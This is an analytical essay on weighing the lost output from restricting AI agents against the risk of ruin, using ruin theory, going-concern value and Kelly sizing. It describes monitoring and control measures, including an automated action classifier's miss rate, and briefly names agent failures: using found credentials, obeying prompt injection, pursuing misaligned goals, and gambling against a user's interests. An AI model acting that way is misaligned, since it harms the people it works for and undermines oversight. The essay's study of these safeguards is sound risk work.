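# Pricing the performance cost of restricting AI autonomy against the risk of ruin

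## What does an organization give up, and what does it risk, when it limits an AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through tools as well as producing text. Given a goal, it can run commands on a computer, edit files, query a database, send an email or make a payment, then look at the result and choose the next step. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers, repair data and handle purchasing. An agent that never waits for a person gets more done in a day, but it can also do more damage before anyone notices. Organizations therefore limit what their agents may do, and each limit reduces the agents' output. An organization can put a price on both the lost output and the chance of a disaster, then weigh one against the other.

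The word "agent" has no settled meaning. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) trace the disagreement back to the 1970s and find that leading developers still disagree. OpenAI defines agents by their ability to accomplish tasks independently for a user, and Anthropic by a model's direction of its own process and tool use. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, starts from the textbook definition, which covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators, and so would include a thermostat. The developers' narrower sense is more useful for pricing risk, because the losses at issue come from actions, and the model's tools determine which actions it can take.

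Autonomy is how much an agent may do before a person or a check must approve it. Osogami proposes measuring it by counting the consecutive actions an agent takes with no human involved. Osogami reasons by induction that if experience shows sequences of a certain length carry very low risk, then sequences one action longer carry low risk, and a regulator can allow the extra action. Osogami is concerned with human extinction, but the measure works just as well inside a company, where an agent that asks before every command has a count of one.

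An agent's autonomy is distinct from its capability, which is what it is able to do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision and grades it by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Zheng, Dong and colleagues built the same separation into ExxonMobil's review process, which they describe in *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026). Reviewers rate an agent's capability from one to five, and that rating caps the level of permission they may grant, also from one to five. At the third level of permission, the agent acts under supervision ("eyes on"). At the fourth, people set goals and limits but no longer approve individual steps ("mind on").

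Zheng and colleagues describe two systems that a company runs one level of autonomy below what they can handle. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could work unsupervised, but a bad repair can corrupt every data set that relies on it, so a person approves the consequential steps. The other helps engineers review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could carry out tasks, but the company only lets it advise, because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment size once the equipment is in the well. In both cases the company gives up work that the system could have done.

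A restriction is any limit on autonomy, and the restriction cost is the value an organization forgoes because of it. The cost can be large. *Regulating AI Agents*, a legal analysis, makes the point bluntly: *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that even effective oversight may undermine the main reason for deploying an agent, which is that it works by itself. (Making the model itself safer through training has a separate cost, the "alignment tax", paid in capability, speed or computing power.)

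An organization that limits an agent weighs the performance it gives up against the risk of ruin, a loss that ends the organization and so all its later earnings. Most agent failures are much smaller, such as a wrong refund or a broken test server, and the firm loses some money and an afternoon of work. But an agent may end the business if it destroys the firm's customer records along with the backups, or pays out more than the firm owns.

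### The main kinds of restriction

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, about the company's coding agent, lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. It may be overeager and finish the job with a password it happened to find. It may make an honest mistake, such as taking a shared resource for a disposable test copy. An attacker may have planted instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads (prompt injection). Or the model may be misaligned and pursue a goal of its own. The defence in every case is to stop the action, so an organization can choose a restriction without knowing which of the four it will meet. The possible restrictions differ a good deal in how much the organization gives up.

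| Restriction | Output given up | Failure it targets |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | The agent waits at every step, and a person spends attention on answering. | A harmful step that an attentive reader would recognise. |
| Sandbox (an isolated computing environment) | Work that needs the network or the host machine stops until someone configures access. | Damage that spreads from the agent's workspace to live systems or to outsiders. |
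| Permissions limited to the task | The agent cannot finish a job that turns out to need wider access. | An error or an attacker exploiting access that the task never required. |
| Automated check before execution | The check uses computing power and stops some harmless actions. | Destructive or unauthorized actions that come too fast for human review. |
| Human sign-off for some classes of action | Payments, deletions and similar actions queue for a person while the rest proceeds. | Mistakes with a high impact or no way back. |
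| Withholding a use altogether | The organization loses everything the agent would have produced there. | Every failure the agent could cause in that use. |

Short of a ban, requiring approval for each action looks like the safest of these restrictions, but it scales worst. The reviewer becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or several run in parallel (Vorwerck, *Running auto mode in production*). Its protection also depends on people reading what they approve, and users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of the prompts they see (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). A sandbox needs little daily attention but a lot of upkeep, because someone has to configure each new capability.

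The automated check is meant to keep most of the safety while giving up less performance. In the version Anthropic describes, a second model reads the user's messages and the action the agent proposes. It does not see the agent's own explanations, so they cannot influence its decision. Actions that only read files, and edits inside the project folder, skip the check. For all other actions, a quick first stage gives a yes or no and leans towards blocking, and a slower second stage reasons through whatever the first one flagged.

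Such a check can err by blocking a harmless action or by missing a dangerous one. In Anthropic's initial tests, the full check blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of dangerous ones, though the second figure rests on only 52 cases. A miss can do far more harm than a false block, because the organization loses whatever the action destroys. After a false block, the agent usually finds another route, and the session goes to a human only after three blocks in a row or twenty in total.

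The principle of least privilege, an old rule of computer security, is to give each user or program only the access its job requires. Governments now apply it to AI agents. The main text is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency and a co-author, released it on May 1. The agencies advise organizations to adopt agentic AI while "never granting it broad or unrestricted access", especially to sensitive data or critical systems.

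In one scenario, an organization puts an agent in charge of procurement and, to reduce friction, gives it wide access to financial systems, email and contracts. It checks those permissions only once, on the first day. Later, an attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and gains all the agent's permissions. The attacker alters contracts and approves payments, and the logs look legitimate because a trusted agent took every action. By giving the agent wide access, the organization avoided the cost of restriction, a little friction on each task every day, but exposed itself to a single loss with no obvious upper limit. With narrower permissions, the break-in would still have been possible, but the attacker could have done less.

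The agencies also recommend credentials that expire when the job ends, a second agent to check new tasks against policy, and human approval for steps such as resetting systems or deleting critical records. They say the system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, never the agent. For now, they advise organizations to give agents only low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to ask whether a repetitive process is needed at all before automating it. Until standards mature, they want deployments to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

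That ranks reducing risk above performance but doesn't specify how much performance to give up for a given reduction in risk. Read literally, it would have a company accept any loss of performance for any reduction in risk, which is presumably not what the agencies intend. Many companies also lean toward caution. Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026) cites a survey of 500 enterprises by Infosys, an IT services company, and HfS Research. Almost 60% said that their most advanced agents perform simple, rules-based tasks, and 12% were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data. Whether that caution is worthwhile depends on how much output each firm forgoes and how much risk it removes.

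### An example company

A hypothetical company with invented figures illustrates the trade-off. The figures stay fixed so that different pricing methods can be applied to the same case. The company earns $20 million a year without an agent and has $20 million of free capital, the reserve from which it can absorb losses. It is considering three policies. Under full autonomy, the agent acts without approval. Under an automated gate, a check of the kind described above screens each action before it runs. Under full review, a person approves every action.

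The obvious way to compare the added earnings with the risk of ruin is by expected value. If ruin means losing the $20 million of capital, the expected value is the added earnings minus the chance of ruin multiplied by $20 million.

| Policy | Added earnings per year | Annual chance of ruin | Expected loss per year | Net gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy | $4.0 million | 1% | $0.20 million | $3.80 million |
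| Automated gate | $2.5 million | 0.1% | $0.02 million | $2.48 million |
| Review of every action | $1.0 million | 0.05% | $0.01 million | $0.99 million |

Full autonomy is far better by this calculation. The gate removes nine-tenths of the risk, but the calculation values that reduction at only $180,000 a year, and the restriction cost is $1.5 million.

Published models of the problem have much the same form. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) weighs the cost of reviewing one action, *c*, against the expected harm from leaving it unreviewed, *h*. If *a* is the share of actions that run without review, its model amounts to an expected cost per action of

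(1 − *a*)*c* + *ah*(1 + β*a*)

where β measures how strongly errors build on one another. When β is zero the answer is all or nothing: review everything if *h* exceeds *c*, and otherwise review nothing. When β is positive, each extra unreviewed action is more dangerous than the last, and the cheapest share is *a** = (*c* − *h*)/(2β*h*) wherever that falls between 0 and 1. In the paper's illustration, an agent whose harm per action is about a third of the review cost should run 78% of its actions unreviewed. At four-fifths of the review cost the share drops to 8%, and once harm exceeds the review cost it is zero. These are conceptual figures, with no data behind them.

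In TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), the engineer Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata points out that an agent can make one wrong decision and then make matters worse with further actions based on it. This is a practical reason to expect β to be positive.

*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) accounts for the severity of harm, so the best level of automation falls as failures become more likely or more severe. In *Beyond Code Generation*, Bhati (2026) treats autonomy as a budget. Within mandatory security rules, the organization chooses the plan with the highest expected value after subtracting computing costs, expected failure losses and human attention, and it sets the weight of each. Bhati also names the error of restricting agents too much, "under-delegation", in which an expensive engineer does routine work that an agent could safely do.

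All of these treat failure as an average loss. That is reasonable for losses a company can take many times, such as refunds and repeated work, because over a few hundred of them it will pay roughly the average per loss. Ruin happens only once, and the example company's calculation leaves out three consequences of this.

The largest omission is the earnings lost after ruin. A company that fails loses its $20 million of capital and also its going-concern value, the present value of its future earnings. Including them can reverse the ranking. Moving from full autonomy to the gate costs $1.5 million a year and cuts the annual chance of ruin by 0.9 percentage points, so the gate is the better choice if ruin costs more than about $167 million. That is the company's capital plus a little over seven years of its present earnings, undiscounted. Full review is much harder to justify. It costs a further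 $1.5 million a year and cuts the chance of ruin by only another 0.05 points, so ruin would have to cost more than $3 billion for full review to be better than the gate.

The calculation also covers only one year. The company takes the same risk every year, and it earns next year's $4.0 million only if it survives this year.

The example assumes a 1% annual chance of ruin under full autonomy, but a real company would have to estimate that chance for an event it has never experienced, and its estimate could easily be several times too high or too low. The effect of such an error depends on the price put on ruin. At $20 million, the gate is the better choice only if the true chance under full autonomy exceeds 7.6% a year. At $100 million, the threshold is 1.6%, and hardly any company could tell a 1% risk from a 1.6% risk by looking at its own history.

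## How do small repeated risks add up to ruin, and what is avoiding it worth?

A company that accepts a 1% chance of ruin this year will probably accept it again next year, for the same reasons. If the annual chance is *p* and each year's risk is independent, the company survives *n* years with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so its chance of ruin over that period is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Over ten years, the example company's chance of ruin is about 9.6% under full autonomy, 1.0% under the automated gate and 0.5% under full review. Over thirty years, the figures are about 26%, 3% and 1.5%.

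The formula also works for single actions. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, or 365,000 a year, a 1% annual chance of ruin means about one action in 36 million is ruinous. That risk is too small to notice by watching the agent for a month.

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue in *The Precautionary Principle* that someone who keeps taking tiny risks of ruin, treating each as a "one-off", will eventually go bust with probability 1. At one chance in ten thousand per exposure, ruin becomes more likely than not after about 6,900 exposures. Taleb and colleagues conclude that any genuine risk of total ruin should be treated as if it were inevitable.

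The theorem holds for a constant risk but not for one that shrinks fast enough. If the example company started at 1% and halved its risk every year, its chance of ever being ruined would be just under 2%. Even when ruin is certain, it can be far off. At the gate's constant 0.1% a year, the average wait is a thousand years, and few companies would pay much to lengthen it. How much a company should pay to put off ruin depends on how much it would earn in the extra time.

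### The price of survival

Suppose a company earns π a year for as long as it lasts, its owners discount future money at a rate *r*, and ruin arrives at a constant annual rate λ. A dollar due in *t* years is worth e^(−*rt*) today, and the company will still be there to collect it with probability e^(−λ*t*). Adding up all future years gives a going-concern value of

*V* = π / (*r* + λ)

The risk of ruin therefore works like an addition to the discount rate. Now suppose a restriction lowers annual earnings by Δπ and the ruin rate by Δλ. The restricted company is worth more when (π − Δπ)/(*r* + λ − Δλ) is greater than π/(*r* + λ), and this simplifies to

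Δπ < *V* × Δλ

where *V* is the value before the restriction. In words, a restriction pays if the earnings it costs each year are less than the going-concern value times the fall in the annual ruin rate. At a discount rate of 8%, the example company's three policies compare as follows.

| Policy | Annual earnings | Annual ruin rate | Going-concern value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy | $24.0 million | 1% | $267 million |
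| Automated gate | $22.5 million | 0.1% | $278 million |
| Review of every action | $21.0 million | 0.05% | $261 million |

The gate wins. It costs $1.5 million a year and buys a reduction in risk worth $267 million × 0.009, or $2.4 million a year. Moving on from the gate to full review costs another $1.5 million a year for a reduction worth only about $140,000. Even full review is better than having no agent, which would leave the company worth $250 million if it faced no other risk of ruin. (These values omit the $20 million of free capital, which ruin would also take. Counting it widens the gate's lead over full autonomy from $11 million to $13 million.)

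The ranking depends on how much the company has to lose. If its base earnings were below about $11 million a year instead of $20 million, and its gains from the agent were the same, full autonomy would be the better choice. A small firm that gains as much from an agent as a large one does should therefore take more risk with it, at least if its owners care only about the firm's value. A discount rate above about 13.4% also makes full autonomy the better choice. A high chance of failing for unrelated reasons has the same effect, because it too is added to the denominator. If the company already had a 6% annual chance of failing from ordinary business troubles, the gate would no longer be worth its cost.

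Pricing ruin at the company's going-concern value also lowers the threshold at which the gate becomes the better choice, from a 7.6% true annual chance of ruin to about 0.64%. The 1% estimate is above that threshold, but the gate would not be the better choice if the true chance were 0.5%.

None of this assumes that the owners dislike risk. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) shows why even a risk-neutral decision maker will give up some reward to survive. In the paper's model, the decision maker has a budget that grows with gains and shrinks with losses, and must stop for good when the budget reaches zero. The value of any choice is its immediate reward plus the value of carrying on, weighted by the chance of still being able to. Losses in the immediate reward are capped at the remaining budget, which encourages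 gambling, while the value of carrying on encourages caution.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues give the example of an AI assistant whose user will leave if their satisfaction falls to zero. A moderate answer gains 7 points on average. An extreme answer averages only 4.5, because it has a 5% chance of losing 100 points. But if the user's satisfaction is at 10 and one answer remains, the assistant can lose only 10 points, so the extreme answer averages 9 points for the assistant and the moderate one 8. The user may still suffer the full loss of 100. The researchers warn that this difference in losses can put an agent's interests in conflict with those of the person it works for, as when an agent that manages a company's money has no liability for the company's debts. The owners of a nearly insolvent company have a similar incentive to gamble, since their creditors would bear most of a further loss.

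### How capital absorbs losses

The going-concern rule takes the ruin rate as given. Actuaries instead derive the chance of ruin from the size and frequency of losses, usually starting from the Cramér–Lundberg model, whose origins go back to 1903. *Ruin probabilities in the Cramér-Lundberg model with temporarily negative capital* (Aurzada and Buck, 2019) sets out the model for an insurer that starts with capital *u* and receives a steady income *c* per year. Losses arrive at random moments, independently of one another, and their sizes all come from the same distribution. Ruin occurs when total losses first exceed the starting capital plus the income received so far.

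A company that suffers an average of *k* losses a year, with average size *m*, loses *km* a year on average. If *km* exceeds its income, ruin is certain whatever its starting capital, as *Computation of ruin probabilities for general discrete-time Markov models* (2013) notes. If income exceeds *km*, the company's reserve tends to grow, so each later year is safer than the last and the company may never fail.

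For losses without a heavy tail, the chance of ever being ruined is at most e^(−*Ru*), where the constant *R* depends on income and the distribution of losses. *Singular Problems for Integro-Differential Equations in Dynamic Insurance Models* (2015) gives *R* = (*c* − *km*)/(*mc*) for exponentially distributed losses, whose likelihood falls by a constant factor with each additional million.

Suppose an agent causes two losses a year, averaging $1 million each. The company sets aside $3 million of income a year to pay for them and holds another $20 million in capital. Working in millions, *R* is 1/3, and the bound is e^(−20/3), or about 0.13%. The exact chance is the bound multiplied by *km*/*c*, or about 0.09%. This is the chance of ruin over the company's whole future, so the company is very safe. It can also add safety cheaply, because each further $6.9 million of capital divides the chance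 by ten.

The chance of ruin is much higher if the losses come from a heavy-tailed distribution, even with the same $1 million average and everything else unchanged. In a Lomax distribution with index 2 and that average, the chance that a loss exceeds $*x* million is 1/(1 + *x*)². Aurzada and Buck give the standard approximation of the ruin probability for heavy-tailed losses, which is *k*/(*c* − *km*) times the area under the loss distribution's tail beyond *u*. With $20 million of capital, this is 2 × 1/21, or about 9.5%, more than a hundred times the earlier figure. The approximation becomes accurate only as capital grows large, and here it is somewhat low; solving the model numerically gives about 12%. Explicit upper bounds are harder to obtain for heavy-tailed losses, and *Computation of ruin probabilities for general discrete-time Markov models* describes the existing ones as often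 conservative.

The difference comes from single large losses. Under the exponential distribution, only about one loss in 485 million exceeds $20 million, so ruin almost always takes an unusual run of losses. One in 441 does under the Lomax distribution, so a single event can ruin the company. Extra capital is also a poor defence, because the company would need more than $2 billion to get back to a 0.09% chance of ruin.

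Yet a manager who judged the agent by a few typical years would usually mistake the company with heavy-tailed losses for the safer one. Its median loss is about $410,000, against $690,000 for the other, because rare disasters account for so much of its average loss.

In this example, limiting the size of each loss reduces the chance of ruin far more than making losses rarer. Halving the frequency of the heavy-tailed losses cuts the approximate chance of ruin from 9.5% to 2.4%. If the company instead leaves the frequency unchanged but sets spending limits and permissions so that no single failure can cost more than $5 million, the exponential bound applies again, and the chance of ruin falls below 0.04%. This assumes that the limits hold, but an attacker or a misconfiguration could defeat them.

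A company in trouble may also be rescued. Aurzada and Buck model an investor who may step in when capital falls below zero and pay until the company recovers. If the investor appears half the time whatever the shortfall, rescue reduces the chance of ruin by only a quarter under their formula in the worked case with exponential losses, because the rescued company starts again with no reserve. For heavy-tailed losses, they prove that if rescue becomes impossible for very large shortfalls, its effect on the chance of ruin vanishes as capital grows. This is because when a well-capitalized company with such losses does fail, the shortfall is usually too large for anyone to cover.

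### Losses that arrive together

The Cramér–Lundberg model assumes that losses are independent, which is doubtful for agents. Copies of one model share its flaws, and a single agent's errors can build on one another.

Klinge and Schmeck (2026), in *Asymptotics of Ruin Probabilities in a Subordinated Cramér-Lundberg Model*, prove that bunching losses together always makes ruin more likely. They study insurers facing hail and earthquakes, but the mathematics doesn't depend on the cause of the losses. In their model, losses follow an irregular clock that sometimes leaps forward, so losses that would have been months apart land at the same moment. The clock keeps normal time on average, so the expected total doesn't change. If the leaps have a heavy tail, bunching can turn light-tailed losses into heavy-tailed ones.

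In one of their simplest examples, the clock runs at half speed and, once a year on average, jumps forward by six months. Using this clock in the worked case with exponential losses raises the bound on the chance of ruin from 0.13% to about 0.5%, even though the company's average losses are unchanged and half of its losses still arrive one at a time.

In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) look for this kind of clustering in records of real agents. They count state errors, which are false claims about the project or its environment, and action errors, which are invalid steps. In one session, a coding agent tried to read a script from the wrong location, although an earlier search had shown the right one. Three minutes later, it reported that a piece of setup was missing, even though it had already inspected code that contained it.

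The study compares two statistical models to test whether knowing about earlier incidents helps predict later ones. Both use the same background information, such as the software project and the time elapsed. One leaves out past incidents. The other is a Hawkes-type model, in which each incident can raise the rate of further incidents, with an effect that fades over time.

The first data set, AgentLogs, records coding agents at work on GitHub. Yan and colleagues use 163 sessions from five software projects and hold back 78 of them, containing 52 incidents, to test predictions. Including incident history improved the log-likelihood score by 15.3 units, with a 90% interval from 6.1 to 25.2. This means the model with memory gave the actual record a probability about a third higher per incident, on average. About two-thirds of the gain came from predicting when an incident would happen and the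 rest from predicting its type.

The second data set, ODCV-Bench, gives agents tasks with conflicting goals and constraints. It has 950 runs by 12 models and 9,017 scored decisions, 270 of which involved a failure such as a malformed command. History improved the score by 4.2 units per thousand decisions, with a 90% interval from 1.9 to 7.0.

This is reasonable evidence that agent errors cluster, but it doesn't establish that one error causes the next. A hard task can produce several errors independently, and Yan and colleagues acknowledge that hidden differences in difficulty could create the same pattern. The AgentLogs result also rests on few repeated incidents, since only 23 of the 52 test incidents followed an earlier one in the same session. In a previous, smaller test, the 95% interval for the gain included zero. Most of the incidents were minor, so they are weak evidence about whether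 disasters cluster.

Yan and colleagues then model when a human should take back control. A project is in one of two modes. In the first, a human directs the work with AI help and chooses how much effort to spend on checking. In the second, the AI works alone with minimal safeguards. The supervisor watches the project's quality and recent incidents and decides how urgently to switch modes. The score rises with progress and falls with operating costs, each handover and instability.

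In this model, Yan and colleagues assume that supervision stops incidents from setting off others but does not affect how bad each one is, and that the supervisor sees every incident immediately. They also choose the costs. The logs provide no test of these assumptions.

In the simulation, a policy that learned to switch modes using a memory of recent incidents did better than leaving either party permanently in charge. The scores below have no natural unit, and higher is better.

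| Policy | AI in control at the start | Human in control at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate best policy with full information | −93.3 | −94.2 |
| Learned switching with incident memory | −93.6 | −94.7 |
| Learned switching without incident memory | −95.0 | −97.2 |
| AI always in control | −98.1 | n/a |
| Human always in control | n/a | −96.0 |

Without incident memory, the switching policy did worse than a permanent human supervisor when both started with the human in control. The benefit of memory also depended on the learning method, since adding it didn't help two other standard algorithms given the same training budget.

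When the AI started in control, the learned policy put the human in control 46% of the time in the base case. That share fell to 0.9% when incidents set off others half as strongly, and rose to 74% when they did so one and a half times as strongly. The policy's response to costs is more useful for pricing autonomy. Raising the fixed cost of human work from 25% below the base case to 25% above it cut the human's share from 76% to 14% and raised the chance of three or more incidents in quick succession from 37% to 57%. When supervision is expensive, even a policy that weighs the risk correctly by its own criteria allows a much higher chance of clustered incidents.

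In this model, however, an incident lowers the project's quality but never ends the project, so the model accounts for instability but not ruin. Yan and colleagues also exclude critical incidents that need an immediate override. Two of the five authors, Roze and Upadhyay, work at a company called Stoa. Its email addresses end in ".insure", which suggests that it is an insurance business. If so, it would have a commercial interest in methods for modelling agent risk.

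### Is ruin beyond cost-benefit analysis?

The going-concern rule puts a finite price on ruin and weighs it against earnings. Taleb and colleagues reject this approach for ruin on the largest scale. They measure harm by adding up destruction over the time it lasts, so they argue that permanent destruction is an infinite harm. Any probability above zero of infinite harm then outweighs any finite benefit. They conclude that whoever proposes an action must show with near-certainty that it is safe, and that the only acceptable strategy is to change the options until ruin is no longer possible.

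They apply this only to systemic and irreversible ruin, such as human extinction, and consider it a matter of preference whether an individual risks everything they own. By that test, one company's bankruptcy is a matter for ordinary risk management, unless the agent's failure spreads far beyond the company that deployed it. It is still tempting to apply the argument to a single company, because bankruptcy is permanent for the company too.

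The claim that ruin has an infinite cost is the weakest step in the argument. It depends on adding up an endless future without discounting, but a company's owners do discount. At a discount rate of 8%, $24 million a year forever is worth $300 million today. One can object to discounting the survival of humanity, but then the case for an infinite cost rests on that ethical judgement rather than on the mathematics of ruin alone.

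A second difficulty is that every option carries some chance of ruin. If ruin has infinite cost, every option therefore has an infinite expected cost, and comparing expected costs can't rank them. Choosing the option with the lowest chance of ruin and ignoring everything else would rank them, but the example company would then prefer full review to the gate and would keep paying for ever smaller reductions in risk until it had no profits left.

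Taleb and colleagues call a version of this objection the paralysis fallacy. They reply that people look before they cross the road, and that one pedestrian's mistake doesn't kill everyone else. They also argue that a long enough record can show a risk to be practically zero, as billions of years of natural variation have done for life on Earth. This is a fair answer to the claim that the principle forbids crossing the road. It helps a company less, because the company has only a short record with its agents and can't bring its chance of failure to practically zero under any policy.

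Restricting agents can also carry a risk of ruin, because a company that holds its agents back may lose its customers to competitors that don't. In the example, the gate's advantage disappears if slower work adds just 0.34 percentage points to the annual chance of going out of business, and a board would find such a small increase very hard to estimate. Both the gate and full autonomy therefore carry a risk of ruin, so treating ruin as an infinite loss doesn't settle the choice between them.

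Taleb and colleagues also reply to this in their case against genetically modified crops. They compare accepting such crops to avoid famine with playing Russian roulette to escape poverty, because safer remedies for hunger exist. The strength of that reply depends on how good the safer alternative is. For the example company, the gate is a good alternative because it keeps most of the earnings that full autonomy would add. A company that had to choose between full autonomy and no agent would have a harder decision.

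Their practical advice is more useful to a company than the infinite cost they assign to ruin. They recommend barriers that stop a shock from spreading, and they prefer removing a dangerous activity to adding machinery that controls it, because the machinery can fail in new ways. For an agent, this suggests removing its access to the backups rather than adding a second model to watch how it uses them. The $5 million cap on a single loss is one such barrier, and a company can justify it by ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

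## How much should an organization expose to an agent under Kelly sizing?

For a company with $20 million of free capital, a $5 million cap on any single loss exposes a quarter of that capital to the agent, which may be too much or too little. In 1956, John Kelly worked out how much a gambler in a similar position should stake on a favourable bet that can be repeated indefinitely. Staking everything each time gives the highest average winnings but almost certainly ends in bankruptcy, and staking very little wastes the advantage. Kelly's rule is to choose the stake that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run.

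For an agent, the stake is the share of capital that its worst permitted action could destroy. An agent that may pay out up to $2 million has a stake of $2 million, however small its usual payments are. Suppose a company exposes a share *f* of its capital. In each period, the exposed capital earns a return *g* if nothing fails, and with probability *p* a failure destroys all of it. Total capital therefore grows by a factor of 1 + *fg* in a good period and shrinks by a factor of 1 − *f* in a bad one. These factors multiply over time, so their logarithms add, and the average growth rate per period settles at

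*G*(*f*) = (1 − *p*) ln(1 + *fg*) + *p* ln(1 − *f*)

A larger stake raises the first term and lowers the second. Growth is highest where the two effects balance, at (1 − *p*)*g*/(1 + *fg*) = *p*/(1 − *f*), and solving for *f* gives

*f** = (1 − *p*) − *p*/*g*

With a 5% return and a 1% chance of failure, the best share to expose is 79%, or $15.8 million for the company with $20 million. With a 4% chance of failure, it is 16%, or $3.2 million. Above about 4.8%, it is zero, because the exposed capital would lose money on average. A $5 million cap does not exceed the best share if the chance of failure is at most about 3.6%.

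### The cost of a wrong estimate

The best share is very sensitive to *p*, the chance of failure, which is the number the company knows least about. If the company exposes 79% of its capital because it believes *p* is 1%, and the true figure is 4%, its capital shrinks by about 2.5% a period. After 100 periods with the expected four failures, it would have 8% of what it started with.

| Share exposed | Growth per period if the chance of failure is 1% | Growth per period if it is 4% |
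|---|---|---|
| 79% | 2.3% | −2.5% |
| 39.5% | 1.4% | −0.1% |
| 16% | 0.6% | 0.1% |

Exposing too little is a much milder mistake. A company that exposes 16% when it could have exposed 79% gives up most of its growth, but it still grows. An uncertain estimate is therefore a reason to expose less than the formula recommends.

The usual way to do this is fractional Kelly, which stakes a fixed fraction of the Kelly share. Staking half keeps about 63% of the growth if the 1% estimate is right, and leaves growth close to zero if the true chance is 4%. *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections* (Ziemba, 2016) reports a simulation in which a gambler starts with $1,000 and makes 700 bets in a row, each with an average profit of 14% on the amount staked. Over 1,000 runs, the median final amount is $17,269 with full Kelly and $8,043 with half Kelly. But full Kelly loses at least half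 the money in 84 runs, compared with 10 for half Kelly, and its worst run ends with $18.

An agent's risks are more lopsided than most of those bets, with frequent small gains and a rare large loss. *On Kelly Betting* (Hsieh and Barmish, 2017) studies a similar gamble, which gains 15% with probability 95% and loses 95% otherwise. Betting the Kelly share, 67% of capital, yields growth of about 4% a bet, but the largest fall from a peak averages 90%. Keeping that average to 20% requires cutting the stake to about 10% of capital, which lowers growth to about 0.9% a bet.

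Hsieh and Barmish also warn about a common shortcut for estimating the best stake, which is to divide the average return by the average squared return. It works when wins and losses are small. In their gamble, it gives a stake of 143% of capital, although even a 100% stake would make capital shrink. For an agent with a 5% return and a 1% chance of failure, it gives an exposure of more than three times the company's capital. A finance team that sizes an agent's permissions with standard mean-and-variance tools could make this mistake without noticing.

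A company can also limit falls in capital directly. *Risk-Constrained Kelly Gambling* (Busseti, Ryu and Boyd, 2016) maximizes growth while keeping the probability that capital ever falls below a fraction α of its starting level under β. That condition is hard to compute with, so the paper replaces it with a stricter one. If R is the factor by which capital is multiplied each period, the average of R^(−λ) must be at most 1, where λ = ln β / ln α. The negative power gives large losses a heavy weight.

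Suppose the company wants less than a 10% chance of ever losing more than 30% of its starting capital. With a 5% return and a 1% chance of failure, the largest stake that meets the stricter condition is about 30%. Growth falls to 1.1% a period, from 2.3% at the full Kelly stake of 79%. At the full Kelly stake, the chance of such a loss would be more than one in four, since a single failure in the first 32 periods would cause it. The condition also limits the chance of ever losing half the starting capital to about 1.1%.

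With one agent, Busseti and colleagues' method amounts to choosing a particular Kelly fraction. With several, it can do better than fractional Kelly, which scales every stake down equally, because it cuts most from the bets that contribute most to the risk of a large fall in wealth. In one test with 19 risky bets, wealth under full Kelly grew by 6.2% a period, with a 40% chance of a 30% fall. Their method cut that chance to 10% with growth of 4.7%, while fractional Kelly at the same risk achieved about 3.5%. In a second test, their method and fractional Kelly did equally well.

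### When the stake is everything

Kelly sizing cannot rank the example company's three policies against each other. Full autonomy, the automated gate and full review all leave some chance of losing the entire $20 million. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so any such chance makes expected growth minus infinity. The formula therefore puts all three below having no agent and scores a 1% chance of ruin the same as a 0.05% chance. Treating ruin as an infinite cost caused the same problem.

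Kelly sizing becomes useful only once the company can expose some of its capital without exposing all of it. Permissions, spending caps and backups that the agent can't reach make this possible. The company can use the going-concern rule to price any remaining chance of total loss, then use Kelly sizing to help decide how large the survivable losses should be.

Even then, a company can easily understate its stake. Ziemba points out that a Kelly bettor is safe from bankruptcy only if capital is infinitely divisible and the bettor doesn't borrow. A company fails well before it loses its last dollar. If a company with $20 million needs $8 million to stay open, it should treat only the other $12 million as capital, so a 79% stake is $9.5 million instead of $15.8 million. An agent can also create debts larger than the company's capital, for example by leaking customers' data, and a cap on payments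 doesn't prevent this. And a company can't set each agent's stake separately if the agents run on the same model, because one flaw could make them all fail together. Ten such agents that can each destroy 5% of capital may amount to a single stake of 50%.

The formula also assumes that every exposed dollar earns the same return. Permissions rarely work that way. Letting a coding agent edit a project may be worth a great deal, while letting it delete the backups earns almost nothing. The balance condition behind the formula still applies, and it gives a price for each further dollar of exposure. That dollar must earn at least

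*p*(1 + *E*) / ((1 − *p*)(1 − *f*))

where *E* is what the company earns in a good period, as a share of its capital. With a 1% chance of failure, the first dollar exposed must earn about 1%. Once half the capital is exposed the next dollar must earn about 2%, and at 90% it must earn more than 10%. The price has no upper limit as the stake approaches everything the company has.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes a similar scheme for managing agents' permissions. An agent would start with a small baseline of authority and lease more, within limits its owner sets, using a budget that refills over time. The price per minute depends on what the authority allows. In the paper's illustration, reading costs 1 unit, writing 3 and administering 9, and repeated requests cost more.

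The price also rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination, such as holding untrusted input, sensitive data and a channel to the outside world in one session. An agent with all three could read an attacker's instructions and send out private files. The price is multiplied by 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the share of the combination the agent already has. The multiplier is 1.5 with one of the three properties and 3 with two, and the system refuses the third at any price. Kelly's price contains the same kind of term, with the share of capital exposed in place of φ.

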